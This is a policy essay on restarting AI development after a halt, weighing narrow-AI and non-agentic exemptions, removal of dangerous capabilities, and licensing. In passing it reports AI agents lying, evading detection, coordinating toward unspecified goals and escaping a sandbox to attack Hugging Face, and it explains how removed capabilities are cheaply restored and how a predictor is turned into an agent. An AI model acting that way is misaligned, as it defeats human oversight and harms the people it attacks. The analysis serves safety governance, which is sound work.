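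Compute thresholds are a weak defence against hazardous biological models. Epoch thinks that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. A hazardous model could therefore be trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI agreement requires no approval.

Supporters of an exemption can reply that the biological danger is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent AI from escaping human control, which a protein model is very unlikely to do. The biological danger exists even without a halt, and governments could address it directly by restricting access to the most sensitive data and models.

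That reply is fair, but it leaves out that a halt would also change where the industry spends its money. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of his book, Aguirre expects companies to move resources from ever-larger models to smaller, more specialised ones. Much of that money and many of the engineers could go to biology, where few models have safeguards. An exemption for narrow AI should therefore come with a separate approval rule for models trained on dangerous pathogen data, whatever their size.

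### Many specialised products depend on general models

An exemption may also restore fewer benefits than people expect. A legal assistant or medical chatbot is often a general language model with extra training and instructions for one field. If nobody can train a better general model, these products will improve much more slowly.

Biology would suffer less from a lack of new general models. Epoch AI's survey includes 253 models that were fine-tuned from earlier ones, and by far the most common starting point was ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Researchers could keep building on models like ESM-2 without a new general one.

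The MIRI agreement would soften the loss elsewhere, because companies could keep their existing general models and adapt them within the 10^23 limit. But it was written in 2025, when running existing models did not clearly seem enough to bring superintelligence much closer. It warned that a halt would have to control inference as well as training once a model could substantially automate AI development. That warning matters more now that companies routinely use their models to help build the next ones. Letting every existing model run would now preserve both more benefits and more danger than in 2025.

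*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can be groundbreaking without being general. It relies partly on a theorem that no single learning method works best on every problem. But the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including countless ones nobody will ever need to solve, so it is little help in judging whether specialised systems would do better in medicine or engineering.

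Aguirre offers better evidence that some of the most capable systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are already narrow. He thinks the world "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, though he accepts that some cures would take longer and counts this as a real loss. But he assumes people could also use general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, and general systems of roughly human ability. A halt that exempted only narrow AI would rule out new versions of both, so the world would lose more than he suggests.

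## Would non-agentic AI be a safe thing to allow first?

Non-agentic AI would be safer to allow first than AI agents, but only while its operator controls what people connect it to. A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals by acting in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has the most detailed plan for a powerful system of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it, but nobody has a working version yet. Anyone with unrestricted access to such a system could make an agent from it by writing a program that acts on its predictions.

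This year's break-ins by AI agents have strengthened the case for treating agency as the danger. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents also tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. A system that only answers questions can't do any of these things by itself.

### Agency comes in degrees

An agent needs actions it can take, a preference for some outcomes over others, and the intelligence to choose actions that lead to the outcomes it prefers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these as a matter of degree. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it picks moves that lead to a win.

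A system that can plan only a few steps ahead is unlikely to carry out a long, complicated scheme, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short planning horizon among the ways to reduce the danger. A system that keeps no memory from one question to the next is also less able to pursue a goal over days or weeks.

A non-agentic exemption therefore differs from a narrow one because it limits what an AI system does with its knowledge rather than the range of that knowledge. A chess engine is narrow but pursues a goal, whereas Scientist AI would be general but have no goals. The non-agentic exemption would restore more benefits, because a general system could help with almost any science. It would also be more dangerous, because a poisoner could use a system's knowledge of chemistry and virology even if the system had no goals of its own.

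### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 plan from Bengio and colleagues combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages over them instead of picking one. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system to help scientists with research, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build even smarter AI more safely.

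*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Software first labels each item of training data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a mathematical proof, or as a record that somebody said something. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false.

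Developers then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer might be 0.05. The ideal answer is a Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by updating some initial beliefs, P₀, on all the data, D. For a statement y in a context x, the Predictor's estimate Q(y | x) should get closer to P₀(y | x, D) as training continues.

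For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The Explainer can make misleading suggestions without doing much harm, because the Predictor checks them.

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, sends questions to the Predictor and decides whether to release the answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold gets two more estimates: the chance that releasing it will lead to serious harm, here 30%, and the chance of the same harm if it releases nothing. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a set threshold. If the chance of harm without an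 answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7.

### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

According to Bengio and colleagues, today's models can pick up unwanted goals from learning to imitate text by people, who have goals, and from later being rewarded for answers that people like. Labelling the data is meant to prevent imitation, because the Predictor learns to explain why people say things instead of saying them itself. A rule called consequence invariance addresses the rewards by requiring that training score a prediction only by how well it fits a fixed set of data, never by what happens after somebody uses it.

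Predictions can still influence the events they are about. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to be right. To remove that incentive, trainers would ask the Predictor what would happen if it gave a particular answer, then repeat the question for other answers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

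The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of Predictors that fit the data about equally well, before training favours some over others. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and few would do that by chance. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous Predictors. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

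The proof is reassuring only if those two numbers are small. The paper argues that they are, but doesn't measure them. Of the two, C is harder to be confident about. Training routinely finds networks that would almost never arise by chance, so the rarity of dangerous ones offers little reassurance unless training doesn't favour them. Consequence invariance is a good reason to think it doesn't, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

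The paper also lacks a finished method for labelling the data, though it sets requirements for the labelling. It accepts that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in the Explainer's output. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the Predictor.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published a design and a safety argument for Scientist AI but has not yet demonstrated a working version. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). That month LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

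The experimental study on LawZero's research page tested other developers' models: Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed each model's internal signals at one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. This matters for safety because a model that can detect signs of training might behave differently during training, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI will work.

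LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's next action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Its staff told Patriquin that they might eventually build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude but had not settled on a product. LawZero is also researching agentic extensions of the Predictor, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). So the leading non-agentic project expects its work to become part of agents. A government that exempted Scientist AI soon after a halt would be permitting a research programme rather than restoring a product, and would have to decide whether the exemption covered the agentic research.

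### Why tools become agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the user the result while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work the same way and be far safer than an agent.

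Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete non-agentic tools. People want tasks done, not just advice on how to do them, and waiting for a human to approve each step is slow. If human decisions take up half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed; if they take up a fraction h, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h. Human involvement may also stop being useful. Branwen writes that in chess matches pairing humans with computers, victories from around 2007 increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

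Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run learns more efficiently. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But a tool can be useful even if some agents outperform it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could help scientists design experiments without any agent to run them, and that may be enough for much of medicine.

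So far, the market has moved toward agents, as Branwen expected. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how language models moved from answering questions to assisting people and then to working as general-purpose agents. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an article on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, companies make their models agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This happened without a halt in place, though. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

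In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described an alternative in which advanced AI is a collection of separate services, each with a set task and limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit and another test it. Together they could do almost anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system pursuing long-term goals across all of them. Some services might be agents, but only within their own task. Branwen's examples, such as trading, are also mostly limited tasks, so Branwen and Drexler could both be right. Competition may favour agents without requiring a single, all-purpose one.

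One of the services in Drexler's picture is AI research. A collection of limited services could design, train and test better and better models with no general agent among them, so exempting non-agentic AI from a halt could let automated AI R&D continue.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and then telling it the result of each action. Suppose a company wants to win a contract. A short program could have a language model write 20 possible emails to the client, then ask the predictor how likely the company is to win if it sends each one. The program sends the email with the highest probability, adds the client's reply to the next round of questions and starts again. At each step it chooses the action a that maximises

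Q(the company wins | action a, everything so far)

The predictor still has no goals and no memory, but the program supplies both.

It is unclear how capable an agent like this would be. It could choose only among the actions that the language model proposed, and it might need thousands of predictions to complete a task, so a model trained to act could well be faster and better. But ordinary language models are a discouraging precedent, because today's language-model agents started out as text predictors. Fornasiere and colleagues do not consider a model goal-directed if it has learned only to predict human text, yet they say that surrounding software or further training can easily make it goal-directed.

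A predictor's answers could encourage people to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the available resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without any hidden motive, because the advice may be correct.

LawZero's answer is to restrict access. Fornasiere and colleagues think two rules might be enough for a public version: users could ask only about facts, and could not ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Another copy of the system would filter out harmful questions. These restrictions might not stop the contract program, which asks only about the consequences of sending an email. Banning questions about how the client will react would stop it, but a ban that broad would also block many useful questions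 about economics and public policy. The harm filter could miss a plan if each step looked harmless. Anyone who obtained the model's weights could remove all these restrictions.

### What a legal rule would have to cover

A rule about the model itself could adopt consequence invariance and forbid any training that rewards a model for the effects of its outputs. Inspectors could look for such rewards in the training code before a run starts. The rule would prohibit much of the reinforcement learning that companies use to make agents, but it would permit pretraining. A company could therefore train a larger text predictor than any today and call it non-agentic. Bengio's group would not consider that model safe, because it would learn to imitate people, including their goals. The rule could also require labelled data, but until someone finishes a labelling method, a regulator could hardly judge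 whether a developer had labelled its data properly.

A rule about the software surrounding a model would specify which tools the model may use and when a person must approve its actions. Companies can set such limits on their own computers, as OpenAI did after its halts this year, but enforcing them across an industry would be much harder. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a product that combines the general model GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. Other firms, including Harvey and Legora, can build their own products on it. Whether one of those products is an agent may depend on a few lines of code that the firm could quickly change. Requiring human approval would help only if people reviewed the actions carefully, and Branwen warns that busy overseers can end up approving actions without properly checking them.

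Governments could instead regulate use, for example by requiring human approval before an AI system moves money or runs AI experiments. This would target the danger most directly, but officials would have to find out what people were doing with their systems.

Non-agency is a worthwhile design aim, but it cannot serve as a legal boundary alone. The same weights can be a predictor at one company and the core of an agent at another, and an exemption for the model would cover both. Non-agency could work better as a licence condition for an operator that keeps the weights on its own servers, limits the questions people can ask and lets no program act on the answers without approval. The licence would also have to limit questions that help with AI research. Building smarter AI is one of the three uses that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, and it is probably what the halt was meant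 to stop.

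## Can general models return with dangerous capabilities removed?

General models could return without some dangerous knowledge, such as details about pathogens. But nobody has shown how to remove skill at hacking, AI research or deception while keeping a model generally capable. Removal is therefore better suited to a halt meant to prevent people from misusing AI than to one meant to keep AI under human control.

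Developers can intervene at four points:

- **Before pretraining**, they can filter hazardous material out of the training data.
- **During pretraining**, they can confine what a model learns from that material to parts of the network that they can later delete. Researchers call this localisation.
- **After training**, they can try to make the model forget, which is called unlearning.
- **During use**, they can leave the knowledge in place and block dangerous requests, or give the full model only to vetted users.

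Filtering and localisation require a new pretraining run, so developers cannot use them while pretraining is halted. Unlearning and blocking can be applied to existing models.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models from scratch to test the effects of filtering their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on all the data. For the others, software searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and cleared about half of them.

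The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they could not compare the answer options. They showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing subject. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved and were still well below the unfiltered model. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering costs less than $100 if suitable data is available.

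Filtering failed a simpler test, in which the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they lacked the facts but could still use them when supplied. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages used together.

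An Anthropic experiment found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, which cut a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's score above chance by a third. Harmless skills did not drop significantly. The difference may be partly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Classifiers are also hard to judge in advance. The one that did best on synthetic documents made the results slightly worse when Chen and colleagues added it to their filter.

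Removing individual tokens from training data, instead of whole documents, can weaken a dangerous capability more while doing less damage to others. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew.

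That trend is encouraging, but the experiments are far from frontier scale. By the usual rule of thumb, training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute used for a frontier model.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, found the same pattern in narrow biological models. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost less than $80 in chip time, even for the largest model. It took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 0.4% of the original training compute and hundreds of times less than the smallest run that needs approval under the MIRI agreement. A halt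 enforced through compute limits would therefore fail to detect people restoring a removed capability.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Localisation changes which parts of the network learn from which text. If only a small group of weights can learn from virology papers, most of the virology ends up there, and deleting the group removes it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the technique and tried it on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error had risen by 0.182 on hazardous biology text and by only 0.032 on ordinary text.

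Localisation is attractive mainly because it tolerates labelling mistakes, which are common. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents but was right about only 44% of those it flagged. A filter like that discards a lot of harmless science and still misses some hazardous documents. With localisation, once a group of weights has specialised in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject mostly change those weights. Shilov and colleagues used localisation to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after unlearning.

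Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version with several switches. Each layer of their network has a core, E₁, and a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so a single training run produced 16 possible versions. A vaccine laboratory could have the virology module while the public did not. Getting the same choice from filtering would take a separate training run for each version.

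The method matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and did better when half the data had no labels. In that test, the model with modules switched off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Some of the ability that remained at 60% is probably general skill at predicting scientific prose rather than knowledge of the removed subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models use the method and that they may never use it.

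### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning takes less compute than other ways of changing a model's knowledge, but it usually hides knowledge instead of removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case where a tiny amount of further training on unrelated material brought back most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

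*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed why a model's answers are poor evidence that it has forgotten something. The researchers trained one model without any Korean text and another with it, then trained the second to copy the first until their outputs were almost identical. When both models were then trained on Korean, the second learned it much faster because its weights still held knowledge of the language.

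A new network with random starting weights did not have this problem. When it was trained to copy the same outputs, a process called distillation, it picked up the wanted skills but not the hidden Korean. Developers could therefore unlearn first and distil afterwards. A variant that uses less computation partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting from scratch. At its strongest setting, it removed capabilities as durably as perfect filtering, using 60–80% of the computation and labels on only 0.01% of the data. But the language models in these experiments had just 100 million parameters. At frontier scale, distillation would need a training run nearly as large as the original, which most proposed compute caps would forbid.

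### Blocking hazardous requests

Filtering at the point of use is the most practical method today, and it is how Fable 5 returned to the market. Filters work much better when built for a specific subject. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a small classifier trained on biomedical text caught 98.9% of hazardous biology prompts and wrongly blocked 0.3% of harmless ones. Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter more than 20 times its size, caught 84.5% and wrongly blocked 11.3%. Another general filter, ShieldGemma, caught only 50.9%.

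An attacker can keep trying to get past even a good filter, such as one that misses one hazardous prompt in 90, and the filter leaves the model's dangerous capabilities intact. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filter switched off. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Since the model had this knowledge, the public's protection came from the filter and the model's training to refuse.

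### Measuring what is left

O'Brien's and Chen's teams both measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test published in 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, plus a section on hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, it was made largely to support work on unlearning, and many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz. O'Brien's team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology section, so they removed the questions that models could guess.

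WMDP is no longer very informative about strong models, because most of them do well on it. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its open model gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Yet the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that the larger version of gpt-oss scored 86.3% on the biology section, about the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the filter achieved without an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, but it clearly left in most of the knowledge that WMDP measures.

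Newer tests are closer to real work. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. ABC-Bench gives AI agents practical tasks in molecular biology. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. Some developers also run uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses all these kinds of evidence for biology, and treats a WMDP chemistry score only as an indication of the model's knowledge.

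Hacking tests have become outdated just as quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes how leading models have outpaced the staged challenges that earlier benchmarks used. Showing that hacking skill has been removed from a model requires a test that can measure the full skill.

### Which capabilities can be separated

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no particular facts. Details about pathogens are precise knowledge, so filtering should work for them if O'Brien and colleagues are right.

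Even there, a very capable model might work out what it was never taught. One commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), a running series of posts, argued that a model would do this with the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere, so developers could not remove the ability without removing that reasoning too. The filtering experiments can't settle whether this would happen, because they used models too weak to attempt it.

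Hacking is harder to separate because much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw can already do much of an attacker's work. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, says it filtered the model's training data to curb its hacking ability, but O'Brien thinks the results on Moonshot's private tests look weak. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues could switch off also provides little evidence that hacking ability can be removed. It had learned from research papers, and the experiment measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

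Automating AI R&D takes programming, mathematics and the ability to plan experiments, so there is no distinct body of facts to leave out. Developers can block it at the point of use, but only crudely. O'Brien, a safety researcher, reports that Fable's safeguards interrupt work on making training hardware run faster but have not interfered with setting up and monitoring training runs. In this case the safeguards hindered a safety researcher while leaving much of AI development open.

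Deception may be the hardest capability to remove. To deceive people, a model has to understand what they believe and how they will react, which it also needs for teaching, negotiating and writing fiction. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving papers on how an AI could scheme or sabotage out of the training data, hoping to make models less able and less inclined to do so, but they did not test the idea. Discouragingly, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to corrupt.

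### If the halt was about losing control

Removing dangerous expertise from a model limits misuse by people who lack that expertise, because the model can't help them much. It does less to prevent loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself and the skills that matter are hacking, AI research and deception. Nobody knows how to remove those skills. Removing knowledge of virology would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their sandbox in July. An agent with internet access could also look up missing facts, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using what it reads later.

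A developer could go further and remove programming altogether. When O'Brien's commenters discussed this, one pointed out that coding is among the main commercial reasons for building these models. A model that couldn't program would also be much less general, and closer to the narrow AI that most halts would allow anyway.

Filtering could still keep specific facts about safeguards from a model. O'Brien notes that without filtering, future models will learn from detailed public accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. Many methods for controlling AI also depend on computer security, so a model that knew less about security would be easier to contain. Filtering is a useful extra precaution, but it does not justify ending a halt that began because developers could not control their models. To end such a halt, a government would need evidence of how the model behaves and how well its operators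 can contain it.

### What a regulator should ask for

A company that wants to resume development because it says it has removed dangerous capabilities should first show what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they filtered, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive". Inspectors would need the filter and samples of both the discarded and retained data.

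They would also need to compare it with a model trained on the unfiltered data. At frontier scale, training that second model would double the cost and create what the halt was meant to prevent. Pairs of smaller filtered and unfiltered models would be a reasonable substitute if the company trained them at several sizes and the gap in dangerous capabilities grew steadily with size.

The finished model should then be tested with its use-time filters off, with search tools and relevant documents available, and on practical tasks as well as questions. Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment shows why even these tests are not enough. Independent specialists should also try to restore the capability, within an agreed budget and under tight security. O'Brien and colleagues argue that resistance to many such attempts is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. These attempts would also help expose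 a model that was hiding a skill. But other testers might succeed where these failed, so the company should state the minimum resources needed to restore the capability rather than guarantee that it is absent.

The regulator must also decide what to compare the model with. The *Beam* report rates the model's biological risk as limited partly because it adds little to what openly available models can already do. That is a fair way to measure added danger, and it means removing a capability from new models achieves less if people can download an older model that has it. But the comparison becomes more permissive each time someone releases a stronger open model, so the regulator should fix the baseline at the start of the halt.

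### Hosted models and released weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter the training data, screen requests, control who may train the model further, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, only changes to the weights themselves still offer any protection. Anyone can turn off the screening, retrain the model, or give it the documents that were filtered out, and nobody can recall the copies.

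In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues gave two reasons to hope that such changes would be enough. First, attackers would need good training data, and even the fairly harmless WMDP dataset and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Second, if the missing facts were easy to find online, attackers could look them up without a model.

O'Brien has since concluded that filtering alone is insufficient for models with public weights. The second argument suited the chatbots of 2025, which mostly supplied information, but AI agents can also automate experiments. O'Brien can program and still gets "tremendous uplift" from these agents, and an attacker who already had the facts could benefit in the same way. A robust safeguard would have to stop a model from relearning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. O'Brien regards that as an unsolved scientific problem.

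Until someone finds a way to stop users from restoring capabilities removed from an open-weight model, a regulator should assume that users will restore them, and permit the release only if the model would be acceptable with those capabilities. A hosted model can meet a lower standard if the company keeps its weights secure.

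## Could development restart only under licence or in a joint international project?

Development could restart only under licence, and a single government could require this of the companies within its borders. A joint international project would be much harder to set up, because governments would have to agree both on who builds the most advanced AI and on stopping everyone else.

### What a licence would cover

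A licence could cover a company, a data centre, a training run or a finished model. Regulators can combine these, as they do in aviation, where an airline, an aircraft design and a pilot each need separate approval.

A company licence suits requirements that change little from one model to the next, such as protecting model weights and reporting incidents. But a developer could get a licence with a modest model and then train a far more dangerous one.

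A data-centre licence makes the operator responsible for what is run on its chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments require cloud-computing providers to block training runs above a set size. The providers already track the size of their customers' runs, so this would need little new monitoring. It would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be policing itself.

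Inspectors could also license each training run, as in the MIRI agreement, or each finished model. Only a finished model can be tested, but by then the company may already be using it internally, and thieves may have copied it. A serious scheme would probably need at least a company licence for security and a separate approval for each large run.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives examples of what a licence applicant might have to show. The draft treaty would require developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to demonstrate suitable safeguards, such as information security, numerical risk estimates, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits, and would ban anything larger. The lower threshold would cover AlphaFold 2, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a regulator using it would spend much of its time on harmless scientific models.

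Under Amodei's proposals for American legislation, which Lifland quotes, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. A company could go ahead unless the government stopped it, so this is a veto rather than a licence. After a halt, the default would have to be reversed, with nothing restarting until a regulator approved it.

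### How a developer could lose its licence

Withdrawing a licence achieves little if the work carries on. Miotti's treaty would require governments to regularly rehearse an emergency stop, for example by showing that they can interrupt a training run around when it crosses the legal limit, or cut off online access to a model.

Perez proposes three legal changes that would also help. Operators would have to maintain a working means of stopping AI agents at every site where someone could halt them. Officials would have emergency power to order a stop at infrastructure such as data centres. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence that a decision to stop depends on.

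The July attack on Hugging Face shows why officials need their own access to evidence. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would not have known whose licence to suspend during those four days.

Withdrawing a developer's licence, even promptly, cannot recover stolen weights. A developer should therefore have to prove its security before training starts, rather than promise to improve it by the time the model is ready.

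### Safety cases or compute limits?

A regulator could grant licences based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. It could instead let approved developers do anything within a fixed limit on computation. People who want AI development to slow down are divided over which approach to use.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases. The article comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. Westover criticises a scheme in which a company, before deploying a model, must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns.

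Westover argues that such a scheme acts too late. A company can create danger without deploying anything, for instance if thieves steal its research and build the model themselves. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. The scheme also gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, so the public could know less about what the strongest models can do.

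Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also make it easy for auditors to favour one company over another.

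An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, illustrates how much evidence a strong case would take with the example of a developer trying to reduce the existential risk from a model to 0.25%. Even under several optimistic assumptions, the developer would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model was safe as if it was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, such evidence divides the odds of danger by 13, lowering a risk of about 3.2% to 0.25%. The essay argues that evidence this strong would be very hard to get, partly because a scheming model might behave well whenever people were testing it.

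A limit on risk must also account for time and the number of developers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that keeps existential risk below 1% a month. A company at that limit for a year would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. If five companies did the same and their risks were independent, the total would be about 45%. A regulator would therefore need to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the licence holders.

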